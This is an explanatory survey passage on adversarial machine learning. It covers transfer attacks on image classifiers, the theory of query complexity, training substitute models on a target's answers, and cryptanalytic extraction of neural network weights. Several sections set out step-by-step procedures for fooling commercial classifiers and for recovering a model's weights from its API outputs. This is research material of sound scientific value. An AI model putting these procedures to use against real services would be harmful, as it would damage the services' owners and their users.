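Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under the same conditions. In their standard set-up, the attacker downloads ResNet-50 and picks a photograph with a known label. The attacker may change each value in the picture by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255 (ε = 16/255, or 0.063), and takes ten steps of 1.6 levels, computing every gradient on ResNet-50. A real attacker then saves the picture as an ordinary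 image file, which rounds each value to a whole brightness level, and sends the file to the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues point out that several published tests skip the rounding, so they use pictures that no image file could store.

The attacker gets no feedback from the target while making the picture, so they can't tell how large a change it needs. The smallest change that fools the surrogate is usually too small to fool the target. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five ImageNet networks on 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. Changes with a typical size of less than 2 brightness levels fooled the network they were made on but transferred poorly. With changes of about 23 levels, which are easy to see, pictures made on one network fooled each of the others 61% to 95% of the time. Random noise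 fooled them much less often.

The target may still correctly classify an example that is just past the surrogate's decision boundary. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, therefore have the attacker use the whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in a wrong answer.

### How much must two networks have in common?

The toy classifier from the white-box example gives an exact answer. It has 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and its cat picture scores 2. Suppose the attacker has a surrogate for the same task, with weights of the same size, whose signs match the target's on a share $p$ of the pixels. FGSM on the surrogate moves every pixel by ε. On the target, a share $p$ of those changes lowers the score and the rest raises it, so the score falls by

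$$10{,}000 \times \varepsilon \times 0.01 \times (2p-1)$$

With ε = 0.03, the score falls by $3(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the fraction of signs on which the surrogate agrees with the target. The fall has to exceed 2, so $p$ must be more than 83.3%. With ε = 0.06, the fall is $6(2p-1)$, and $p$ only has to be more than 66.7%. A surrogate that agrees on 70% of the signs fails at the smaller budget, where the score falls only from 2 to 0.8, and succeeds at the larger one, so success at a larger budget is weaker evidence that the surrogate matches the target closely.

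Demontis and colleagues derive a general version of this result for a budget on the overall length of the change. Suppose the loss changes in a straight line over the distance the attacker moves the picture, and let $\hat L$ be the surrogate's loss and $L$ the target's. The attacker steps a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, which raises the target's loss by some amount. A white-box attacker who steps the same distance along the target's own gradient raises it by more. The ratio of the two is

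$$R = \frac{\nabla_x \hat L \cdot \nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x \hat L\|_2\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2}$$

which is the cosine similarity between the two gradients. If it is 0.3, the transfer attack gets 30% of the white-box gain. In the toy classifier the cosine similarity is $2p-1$, so the 83.3% threshold corresponds to a similarity of 0.67.

In their analysis, transfer also depends on the size of the target's gradient and on how much the surrogate's loss would change if someone retrained the surrogate on fresh data from the same source. A target whose loss reacts strongly to small input changes is easier to attack from any surrogate. If retraining would change the surrogate's loss a lot, many of the increases in loss that the attack finds exist only in this copy of the surrogate. Simpler models vary less, and Demontis and colleagues found that they typically make better surrogates.

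Researchers usually allow a large budget. Wang, Ge and colleagues call ε = 16/255 common practice, and at that budget an attack on the toy classifier would need only 66% of the signs to agree. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how transfer changes with the budget. They made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with seven attacks and tried them on three newer networks, using 500 pictures that every network labelled correctly. At 16/255 the best attack, OPS, fooled the three networks 71.9% of the time on average. At 4/255 it fooled them only 14.3% of the time, although it still fooled ResNet-50 on 96.4% of the pictures.

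Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that much of the success at 16/255 comes from ordinary damage to the picture, which would lower any network's accuracy. The toy classifier suggests another explanation, that the networks share a direction only weakly and a large budget makes up for this. The noise test by Liu and colleagues slightly supports the second explanation, since random changes of similar size did much less harm, though a patterned change can spoil a picture in ways that noise doesn't. Under either explanation, success rates at 16/255 are weak evidence of how well an attack would work if the changes had to go unnoticed.

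### Keeping the example from fitting only the surrogate

Ten steps of plain PGD produce a perturbation that fits the surrogate too closely to transfer well. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, PGD without a random start, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the pictures but ViT, a vision transformer, on only 7.5%. A single FGSM step did much worse on ResNet-50 and better on all the other networks. The table gives success rates for some of the attacks at ε = 16/255. The first six rows use only ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

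| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| PGD, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| With momentum, resizing and padding | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| MEF, which looks for flat peaks | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| OPS, which averages over many random variations | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |
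| Momentum, on four convolutional networks at once | 99.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 32.2% |

Momentum replaces the gradient at each step with a running total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

The division puts every gradient on the same scale, and $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total is kept. The total grows at pixels where the gradient keeps the same sign from step to step, and stays small where the sign keeps changing. These sign changes tend to come from small irregularities in the surrogate's loss, which another network is unlikely to share.

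Input variation addresses the same problem by altering the picture. Before computing each gradient, the attacker resizes the picture at random and pads it back to full size, so the change has to work on many slightly different versions of it. Other attacks shift the picture, rescale its brightness, mix in a little of a photograph from another class, or cut it into blocks and transform each block separately. MEF samples points around the current picture and looks for places where the loss is high throughout the neighbourhood. If the target's loss has roughly the same shape as the surrogate's but is slightly displaced, a broad peak will still overlap with the target's where a narrow one would miss it. Many recent attacks need more computing time because they average the gradients of several altered copies of the picture at each step.

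The last method, which Liu and colleagues introduced for large networks, is to attack several surrogates at once. They averaged the probabilities that the surrogates gave to each label and attacked the average as if it came from one network. When they used four of their five networks as surrogates, the remaining one labelled at most 6% of the altered pictures correctly, even though the changes were smaller than in their attacks with one surrogate.

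In the toy classifier, suppose the attacker has three surrogates that each match the target on 80% of the signs. An attack built on any one of them fails at ε = 0.03, because it lowers the score by 1.8 and the attacker needs a drop of 2. Averaging the three amounts to a majority vote on each pixel. If their errors are independent, the vote is right on 89.6% of the pixels ($0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2$), the score falls by 2.4, and the answer flips. But if all three are wrong about the same pixels, the vote is still right on only 80%, and the attack fails.

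The last row of the table looks like a mixture of the two cases. The attacker built the examples using ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3, and they fooled these four networks between 99.4% and 100% of the time, as expected when the attacker has the weights. They fooled ViT 32.2% of the time. This is more than twice the 14.5% that momentum achieved with ResNet-50 alone, but far below the rates on the four convolutional networks, which evidently share many features that a transformer lacks. Swin, a transformer that processes the picture in local windows, was easier to fool, at 65.3%.

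An attack can transfer well between different architectures. Using only ResNet-50, OPS fooled ViT on 90.6% of the pictures. But when Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran OPS on their own networks, it fooled a vision transformer 65.0% of the time with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 8.2% of the time with a limit of 4/255.

In the benchmark, several attacks published as improvements turned out weaker than VMI-FGSM, an earlier momentum attack that also averages gradients around the current picture. Wang, Ge and colleagues blame unfair comparisons of new methods with weak ones. The success rate also seems to count mistakes that the target would have made anyway. One adversarially trained target mislabelled 39% to 50% of the pictures under most attacks, and 39.7% even under plain PGD, which had little effect on ViT. That target probably mislabelled nearly 40% of the pictures without any attack.

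### Aligned gradients and similar boundaries

Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five ImageNet networks were nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities close to 0. Yet examples built on one network fooled the others most of the time, and a single step along one network's gradient transferred about as well as a hundred steps of optimisation. These results are unexpected if transfer depends on the cosine similarity between gradients, because networks that transfer well should then have similar gradients.

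A rough calculation partly explains how an attack that makes a large change to the image could transfer between networks whose gradients are almost perpendicular. Szegedy and colleagues needed an average change of only about 0.0065 per pixel to make AlexNet answer "ostrich". Liu and colleagues allowed about 23 pixel levels, or 0.09, which is fourteen times as much. If the loss rose linearly, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.07 to the target's gradient would then be enough. That is more than twenty times the typical similarity of a random direction in a 224-by-224 image, which is about 0.003.

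The weak part of this calculation is its assumption that the loss is linear, as Liu and colleagues' own maps show. They altered a photograph of an anemone fish by varying amounts in two directions, the gradient of VGG-16 and a random direction at right angles to it, and recorded which label each of the five networks gave at every point of the plane. Moving along VGG-16's gradient quickly misled all of the networks. Moving the opposite way at first makes the correct label more likely, but it also misled them after a much smaller change than moving in the random direction did. If the loss were linear, moving the opposite way would keep making the correct label more likely. All of the networks seem to be sensitive along that line in both directions.

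The maps support a different explanation, that attacks transfer because the networks have similar decision boundaries. Each network's region of correct answers was a small patch around the original picture, and the edges of the patches nearly coincided, so a step that leaves one network's patch usually leaves the others' too. VGG-16's patch also had a small hole where VGG-16 was wrong and the other four networks were right. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change could easily end up in such a hole, which would explain why the tiny changes transferred poorly.

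This explanation rests on very few pictures, and it leaves open why the boundaries coincide, so it redescribes transfer more than it explains it. Similar architecture isn't the reason, since examples made on VGG-16 reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 17%, compared with 18% and 21% for examples made on its close relatives ResNet-152 and ResNet-101.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues looked for as many directions as possible that fool a network and are all at right angles to each other. They found that adversarial examples fill a connected region of about 25 dimensions. The more dimensions such a region has, the likelier it is to overlap with another network's, and they found that two networks shared a significant part of theirs. The boundaries of different networks were also close together in every direction they tried, including harmless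 ones. However, they gave examples of settings in which transfer doesn't occur, so a shared task doesn't guarantee it.

Evidence for a shared region also comes from an attack that queries its target. *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) measured how well a combination of gradients from up to nine other networks could reproduce the gradient of a CIFAR-10 target. These gradients did clearly better than the same number of random directions, and an attack that searched only among them failed less often.

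Ensembles can succeed even though different networks' gradients are nearly perpendicular, partly because combining surrogates increases the similarity to the target's gradient. If $m$ surrogate gradients are at right angles to each other and each has a cosine similarity of $c$ to the target's gradient, their best combination has a similarity of $c\sqrt{m}$. For example, four surrogates with a similarity of 0.1 each would reach 0.2 together. Dissimilar surrogates help here because a duplicate would add nothing.

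### Patterns that people do not notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that training pictures contain patterns that help predict the label but that people don't notice or use. A network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that works. Two networks trained on the same kind of pictures will learn many of the same patterns, so a small change that imitates the pattern for "cat" will make both label the picture a cat.

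Their main experiment tested whether adversarial changes really contain such patterns:

1. Take a training picture, for example of a dog, and choose a wrong label at random, for example "cat".
2. Change the picture slightly, until an ordinary trained network labels it "cat".
3. Store the picture with the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result from scratch.
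5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The new network got 63% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. If adversarial changes were just quirks of the first network, it should have done no better than guessing. In a harder version, the researchers always moved the label to the next class on the list, so every dog was labeled as the same wrong animal and anything visibly dog-like in the training pictures pointed to a wrong answer. The new network still got 44% right, and it could have learned the correct connection only from the slight changes.

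The explanation also implies that network types that learn more from the relabelled pictures should be easier to fool with examples built on the network used to alter those pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues found this across several architectures.

The journal *Distill* published several replies the same year. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network learned nothing, so some adversarial examples are quirks of a single network. Gabriel Goh examined whether the 63% might partly come from patterns that people do notice, which can leak in when the labels are random. He found signs of such a leak in the random version and none in the harder one, so the 44% is the stronger evidence.

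Nakkiran's result fits well with how momentum and input variation work. A gradient contains changes that imitate shared patterns and changes that exploit the surrogate's quirks, and these methods work by discarding the quirks. But this doesn't fully explain transfer between architectures. ViT and the four convolutional networks are all trained to label ImageNet photographs, yet examples that fooled all four fooled ViT less than a third of the time. To explain this, we have to add that architecture affects which patterns a network learns, and the theory doesn't predict how large that effect should be.

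### Robust surrogates

Adversarial training stops a network from relying on patterns that an attacker can erase or imitate with a small change, so the network has to use sturdier ones. If transfer comes from shared patterns, examples made on an ordinary network should fail on an adversarially trained target. Examples made on the adversarially trained network should transfer better to ordinary networks, because they have to alter patterns that ordinary networks use too.

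Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested this in *Defense That Attacks* with 36 architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. For the main comparison, they used four small networks to make adversarial examples from 2,000 ImageNet pictures, with ε = 16/255, and tested them on eight larger networks. The table gives the larger networks' average accuracy on the altered pictures, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

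| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

The fair comparison is down each column, where the targets are the same. A robust surrogate lowers accuracy by 35 points more than an ordinary one does against adversarially trained targets, but by only 6 points more against ordinary targets. Awad and colleagues stress the contrast between 13.2% and 32.9%, but those numbers come from different targets, and adversarially trained networks usually label fewer clean pictures correctly.

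Wang, Zheng and colleagues found a larger effect on ordinary targets. Plain PGD on an adversarially trained Swin fooled ordinary networks on 78.5% of the pictures at 16/255, compared with 6.2% on an ordinary ResNet-50. With the Swin as surrogate, plain PGD also did better than OPS did with ResNet-50.

They also looked for what robust networks have in common. For each picture and network, they mapped which pixel values raise the loss when increased, which lower it, and which have a gradient too small to matter, then measured how similar the maps were. Maps from two ordinary networks had a similarity near zero, consistent with the perpendicular gradients Liu and colleagues found. Maps from two adversarially trained networks were consistently similar, even across architectures, and their sensitive pixels clustered on the object in the picture.

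At 4/255, however, this shared sensitivity lets few adversarial examples transfer. PGD examples made on one adversarially trained classifier fooled the others only 5.8% of the time on average. That is partly because these classifiers are hard to fool even with white-box PGD, which succeeded between 14% and 42% of the time, but the transfer rate is still well below the white-box rate.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues report a much more alarming figure for purifiers, programs that clean a picture before passing it to a classifier. Using only one surrogate purifier, their attack had an average success rate of 80.4% at 4/255 on purifiers of several kinds. But to isolate the effect of the purifier, they had the surrogate and the targets all pass the cleaned picture to the same ResNet-50, whose weights the attacker had. The figure therefore describes an attacker who knows the classifier's internals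 and has a good substitute for the purifier. With a poor substitute, a simple averaging filter, the success rate on DiffPure, a purifier built on an image generator, fell from 63.6% to 7.4%.

### Choosing the wrong label

The toy classifier has only two labels, so any wrong answer is the one the attacker wanted. With 1,000 labels, an attack can cause an error without producing the attacker's chosen label. Liu and colleagues made targeted examples on single networks. Every example produced the chosen label on the network it was made on, but on the other networks the examples did so 0% to 4% of the time.

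Their maps suggest that this happens because the networks have similar boundaries around the correct label, but the labels beyond those boundaries differ much more. In the plane around the anemone fish, the first wrong label was "orange" for all three ResNets, but farther out even their labels differed. No network's map contained more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so an attacker who follows one gradient will usually not come across the label they want.

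Ensembles also helped targeted attacks transfer. With four surrogates and larger changes, of about 30 brightness levels, the held-out network gave the chosen label between 11% and 46% of the time. Liu and colleagues then sent the pictures to the commercial service Clarifai.com without knowing its model, its training data or its list of labels. Of the targeted examples made on an ensemble, 76% got labels unrelated to the true content, and 18% got labels close in meaning to the chosen one, compared with 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone. For a picture of a pug aimed at "sea lion", the service returned "sea seal" and "ocean". The researchers judged the closeness of the labels by eye, so these percentages are approximate.

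Ten years later, targeted transfer is better but still unreliable. Wang, Ge and colleagues ran the attacks for 300 steps at ε = 16/255. The best on average was L2T, which learns which transformations to apply to the picture and was not designed for targeted attacks. Using only ResNet-50, it produced the chosen label for 80.5% of pictures on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT. The basic ensemble that had fooled ViT on 32.2% of pictures never produced the chosen label on that network. On an adversarially trained target, L2T produced the chosen label 0.2% of the time.

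The attacks that Wang, Zheng and colleagues tried succeeded less often. The best of them produced the chosen label on other networks 11.7% of the time on average with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and 0.3% with a limit of 4/255. An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer and can't query the target is still unlikely to succeed, unless the target is similar to the surrogate and the perturbation can be large.

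### Is a surrogate a model of the target or of the task?

Demontis and colleagues trained a surrogate and a target to tell 8s from 9s, each on its own set of 5,900 pictures. They trained the surrogate without querying the target. Whatever the two models had in common was therefore prior knowledge, in the sense used earlier, and came from the digits and the way people train such models.

Most transfer attackers would use the same downloaded ResNet-50 against any image classifier, and could send one finished picture to a hundred different targets. Suya and colleagues warn about surrogates that have training data in common with the target, but Yan and colleagues showed that this overlap isn't always necessary. Their surrogates cut the mean number of queries by up to half and the median by up to three quarters, even when trained on a small dataset with no pictures in common with the target's.

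Some of the features a surrogate network learns are not specific to its task. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) describes an attack trained only against ImageNet networks and tested on classifiers for other image collections, with changes of at most 10 brightness levels. After the attack, a classifier for 200 species of birds got 29% of its pictures right, and one for aircraft got 37%. The attack had little effect on a classifier for house numbers, which still got 86% right, when well-trained ones usually score above 90%. This difference is what one would expect if the attack exploits patterns common to photographs, because birds and aircraft look much more like ImageNet photographs than house numbers do.

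Demontis and colleagues argue that an attack transfers to the extent that the surrogate's gradient resembles the target's. If so, a successful surrogate is an approximate copy of one part of the target's internals, even if the attacker didn't intend to make one. But the attacker can't check or improve the resemblance without interacting with the target.

If an attacker would choose the same surrogate whatever the target, the surrogate is a model of the task. An attacker who picks a transformer because the target is a transformer has used a fact about the target, though a much smaller one than its weights. Training a surrogate on the target's own answers uses more information about the target and requires queries. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' results show how much it helps to match the target's architecture or kind of training. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255, plain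 PGD succeeded on 0.4% of images when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, which had the same architecture but a different kind of training. It succeeded on 7.0% with an adversarially trained Swin, which had the same kind of training but a different architecture, and on 32.2% with the target's own weights.

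## Can enough queries replace knowledge of the internals?

Against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, attacks computed on even a similarly trained surrogate did much worse than attacks that used the target's own weights. Queries might close that gap, because the target's answers contain information about this particular network that no surrogate has. Głuch and Urbanke ask how many queries a black-box attacker needs to do roughly as much damage as the best possible white-box attack.

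### Query complexity

For a classifier $f$ and a budget ε, let $AR(f,\varepsilon)$ be the share of inputs for which some allowed change produces a wrong answer. An attacker with the weights and unlimited computing time would find all of these inputs. The black-box attacker sends $q$ queries, choosing each one in light of the earlier answers, and gets one of two labels back each time. The attacker then has to commit to a rule $p$ that changes every possible input by at most ε, and $AR(f,p)$ is the share of inputs on which the rule causes an error. The query complexity is the smallest $q$ with which some attacker achieves

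$$AR(f,p)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,AR(f,\varepsilon)$$

with probability at least 0.99 over the random draw of the training examples. If 60% of inputs have an adversarial example, the rule must work on 30%. The attacks that follow a target's scores or labels start again with each new picture, whereas here one batch of queries has to serve for all inputs.

The attacker in this definition has unlimited computing time and knows the data distribution, the correct answer for every input and the learning rule. They lack only the $m$ training examples and any random choices made during training. With those, the attacker could retrain the target and would need no queries. Query complexity therefore measures how unpredictable the outcome of training is. Many developers train image classifiers on public datasets, so a real attacker may already have most of the training examples. In that case, the main unknowns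 are the random starting weights and the order in which the network saw the examples.

### Counting the attacker's possible rules

After $q$ queries with two possible answers each, the attacker has seen one of at most $2^q$ sequences of answers, and can end up with at most $2^q$ different rules. Let $P$ be the highest probability with which any single rule, fixed in advance, does half the white-box damage to a freshly trained classifier:

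$$P=\sup_{p}\ \Pr_{S,B}\Big[AR(f_{S,B},p)\ \ge\ \tfrac12 AR(f_{S,B},\varepsilon)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the training sample, $B$ stands for the random choices in training, and $f_{S,B}$ is the resulting classifier. Together, $2^q$ rules can succeed with probability at most $2^qP$. If the attacker may fail with probability at most $\kappa$, then

$$q\ \ge\ \log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{P}$$

Suppose training could produce a million equally likely classifiers and each needed its own rule. Then $P$ is one in a million, and an attacker who may fail 1% of the time needs at least 20 queries. If one rule works on nearly every classifier that training could produce, as when a transfer attack succeeds, the bound falls to zero. Głuch and Urbanke describe the bound in terms of the entropy, or unpredictability, of the decision boundary.

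They apply it first to the nearest-neighbour rule, which stores the training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. In their test task, the inputs lie on two parallel line segments of length $m$, one for each class, and the sample has $2m$ points. The boundary between the classes varies with where the sampled points fall, and where they are sparse it cuts into one of the segments. Its shape in one place depends only on the points nearby, so queries in one stretch reveal nothing about a distant one, and the attacker needs on the order of $m$ queries. The theorem covers an attacker who wants a share $1-\lambda$ of the white-box damage, where $\lambda$ depends on the distance between the segments. It doesn't establish the result for an attacker who wants half of that damage.

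A straight line fitted to the same data would be much easier to attack. Two binary searches find two points on the line, which are enough to determine it. With 20 queries per search, the attacker locates each point to within about a millionth of the search range, regardless of how many examples the developer trained on.

The other main example is a quadratic network, which has one hidden layer and squares the values there. It separates points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in $d$ dimensions, and its boundary is an ellipsoid. In an earlier experiment with $d=500$, such a network had an estimated error rate of about $10^{-20}$, yet roughly half of the points had an adversarial example within a distance of 0.18. The spheres look the same from every side, so the ellipsoid's orientation is random and the attacker has to discover it. Głuch and Urbanke argue that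 this takes at least on the order of $d$ queries, even if the network is wrong on 1% of inputs. They prove it for a simplified network whose errors all fall in one randomly placed cap of a sphere, again for achieving a share $1-\lambda$ of the damage. Extending the proof to real quadratic networks depends on a conjecture that their errors are no easier to find. An ellipsoid takes about $d^2$ numbers to describe, so the researchers expect about $d^2$ queries to be enough, or 250,000 when $d=500$.

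High accuracy also gives a classifier some provable protection. If its error rate is $\delta$, an attacker with the weights could mislead it on a share $\eta$ of inputs, and no input near the data is misclassified in more than a share $C\delta$ of training runs, then an attacker limited to queries needs at least $\log_2(\eta/3C\delta)$ of them. With $\delta=10^{-20}$, $\eta=\tfrac12$ and $C=1$, the bound is 64 queries, which is little protection for such an accurate classifier.

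### The cost of optimising without gradients

Optimisation theory gives another estimate of what an attacker loses without the weights. Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017), in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, analysed methods that compare a function's values at two nearby points along a random direction, much as NES does. For convex functions, which have no misleading local minima, these methods need at most about $d$ times as many steps as methods that use the gradient. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization*, found the same factor when the values are noisy. Using pairs of values instead of gradients increases the error after a given number of steps by a factor of at most $\sqrt d$. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so $d$ times as many steps make up for the difference. They also proved that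 no method limited to pairs of values can do much better in the worst case.

The factor comes from how little a random direction has in common with the gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient, $v$ a random direction of length 1, and $c(v)$ the curvature of the function along $v$. Near the current point, the best step along $v$ improves the function by

$$\frac{(g\cdot v)^2}{2\,c(v)}$$

On average $(g\cdot v)^2$ is $|g|^2/d$. If the function curves equally in all directions, each step therefore makes $1/d$ of the progress of a gradient step. Now suppose the function changes along only $s$ of the $d$ directions. A random $v$ lies mostly in directions that have no effect, so the curvature along it falls by a factor of $d/s$, and the attacker can take a longer step. Progress is then $1/s$ of a gradient step's, and $d$ drops out. The cost depends on the number of directions that matter. (An attacker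 with a perturbation budget can't always take the longer step, because changes that don't affect the answer still count against ε.)

Backpropagation gives a white-box attacker all $d$ entries of the gradient for about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network, while a black-box attacker gets one number per query. For Inception v3, replacing ten gradient steps at the worst-case rate would take about 2.7 million measured slopes, yet Square Attack needed 197 queries on average. The theorems behind the worst-case rate assume a convex loss, so they don't strictly apply to neural networks, and regularities in real gradients leave the attacker far fewer unknowns than in the worst case.

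### Training a copy on the target's answers

A real attacker can carry out one batch of queries for all inputs by training a surrogate on the target's answers, which is the experiment that Głuch and Urbanke's definition imitates. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, call such a network a substitute. Their attacker sees only labels and has no large collection of labelled pictures:

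1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task.
3. Query the target for the label of every input in the set, and train the substitute on the results.
4. For each input, use the substitute's gradient to find which way to move each pixel to raise the score for that label. Add a copy of the input with every pixel moved by 0.1 in that direction.
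5. Go back to step 3 with the enlarged set, which doubles in size each round.
6. After a few rounds, run a white-box attack such as FGSM on the substitute and send the results to the target.

A set of 100 digits grows to 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Step 4 matters because the choice of queries determines what the substitute learns. When Papernot and colleagues queried random noise instead, the substitutes learned nothing useful.

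"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" tested its attack on services run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. The researchers uploaded MNIST digits to each service, which trained a classifier without showing them how. The targets were therefore simple models that the researchers had set up themselves, though they couldn't see the internals. With ε = 0.3, MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits, or 78.72% when the substitute started from 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad. With a logistic regression substitute and 800 queries, the rates were 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google. Refining the choice of queries raised Google's rate to 97.72% with 2,000 queries. These rates include digits that the services misread without any attack, about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for the others.

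The substitutes were poor classifiers. The one based on trackpad digits classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, and the one that started from MNIST digits 81%. That hardly matters to an attacker who only needs a substitute whose gradient points in a useful direction. Papernot and colleagues also conclude that the substitute's architecture has little influence, but their figures only partly support this. Against a local digit network with ε = 0.4, nine architectures gave transfer rates from 43% to 76%, and the highest rate came from an exact copy of the target's architecture.

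In some tests, attacking a substitute worked better than attacking the target with its own weights. Papernot and colleagues adversarially trained a digit network with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. FGSM succeeded 10.12% of the time using the network's own gradient and 38.54% of the time using a substitute's. The training had masked the network's gradient near each digit, while the substitute, which had learned only from labels, still had a usable one. An attacker with the weights could train the same substitute, so the lower success rate shows only that the one-step attack used the weights poorly. When the researchers trained the network with ε = 0.3, the two attacks succeeded only 0.91% and 1.31% of the time, respectively.

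### Solving for the weights

For some models, an attacker can compute the target's weights instead of training a substitute to imitate it. This is the most complete form of model extraction, which covers any reconstruction of a model from its answers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) starts with logistic regression, which returns the probability $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)})$. Taking the logarithm of the odds gives a linear equation in the weights $w$ and the constant $\beta$ for each answer. With $d$ inputs there are $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ random queries are almost always enough to find them.

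The toy classifier is a logistic regression with 10,000 weights and a constant of zero, so 10,001 queries reveal it completely. A pixel-by-pixel attack takes 6,668 queries to flip one picture, and it also partly extracts the model by revealing the signs of two thirds of the weights. Those signs are the same for every picture, so an attacker could flip a second cat picture with the same score without further queries. In a deep network the gradient changes from picture to picture, so an attack on one picture reveals much less about the next.

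Tramèr and colleagues extracted models they had trained in their own accounts on commercial services. They needed 650 queries to copy a digit classifier on Amazon's service and 4,013 to copy a decision tree on BigML's. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. When the attack used only labels, it took up to 100 times as many queries, and the copies matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

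Deep networks need a different method, which Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) described in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They compare the weights to the secret key of a cipher, and their attack works on networks made of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The graph of the network's output is therefore made up of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which one neuron's sum is exactly zero.

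Take a network with a single neuron, $f(x)=5\max(0,\,2x_1-3x_2+1)$. The attacker walks along a line of inputs until the slope of the output changes, and uses binary search to locate the crease. From a point on the crease, the attacker moves a small distance $h$ both ways along each input and computes

$$f(x+h)+f(x-h)-2f(x)$$

On a flat piece the result is always zero. At the crease, with $h=0.01$, it is 0.10 along $x_1$ and 0.15 along $x_2$, so the sizes of the two weights are in the ratio 2 to 3. Moving both inputs up and down together gives 0.05. Weights of the same sign would give 0.25, so the signs must differ. The attacker now knows the neuron's weights up to a common factor, and finds the overall sign with a separate test. In a larger network, neurons that aren't at a crease contribute zero, so the method isolates one neuron at a time. Once the attacker knows every neuron in the first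 layer, they can compute the second layer's inputs and repeat the process there.

An attacker doesn't need to recover the common factor that scales a ReLU neuron's incoming weights. Doubling those weights and halving the outgoing ones doesn't change the network's outputs, and so doesn't change its gradients with respect to the input.

Carlini and colleagues extracted a copy of a digit-recognition network with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3.0 million queries ($2^{21.5}$), or roughly 30 per parameter. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about $2^{-25}$ on any input, so a white-box attack on the copy is practically equivalent to one on the target. But the attacker had to know the architecture, send arbitrary inputs, and see the raw output at 64-bit precision.

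Later work has relaxed several of these conditions. The 2020 attack needed computation that grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced this to polynomial time, and its new techniques took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer for a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. Carlini and colleagues had thought that returning only a label would easily defeat their attack, but *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports extracting networks of up to 100,000 parameters from labels alone.

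Hiding the architecture doesn't stop extraction either. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) guess the width of each hidden layer, counting up from one neuron, and run part of the extraction for each guess to test it. If the guess is too large, for example, the weights computed for the next layer end in zeros, one for each neuron that doesn't exist. On a network with 4,020 parameters, one version of the attack used about 560,000 queries ($2^{19.1}$), slightly fewer than the 2020 attack used when given the architecture.

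In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) work out a convolutional network's architecture from the pattern of zeros in the recovered weights. Each convolutional neuron takes input from only a small square of the image, so its nonzero weights show the size of the filter. The spacing between neighbouring neurons' squares shows how far the filter moves at each step. The method works with scores or labels. The table compares extractions for which the papers give query counts.

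| Target | What it returns | What the attacker knows about its structure | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier on Amazon's service (Tramèr and colleagues) | Probabilities | It is a logistic regression | 650 |
| Digit network, 100,480 parameters (Carlini and colleagues) | Raw output | Full architecture | 3.0 million |
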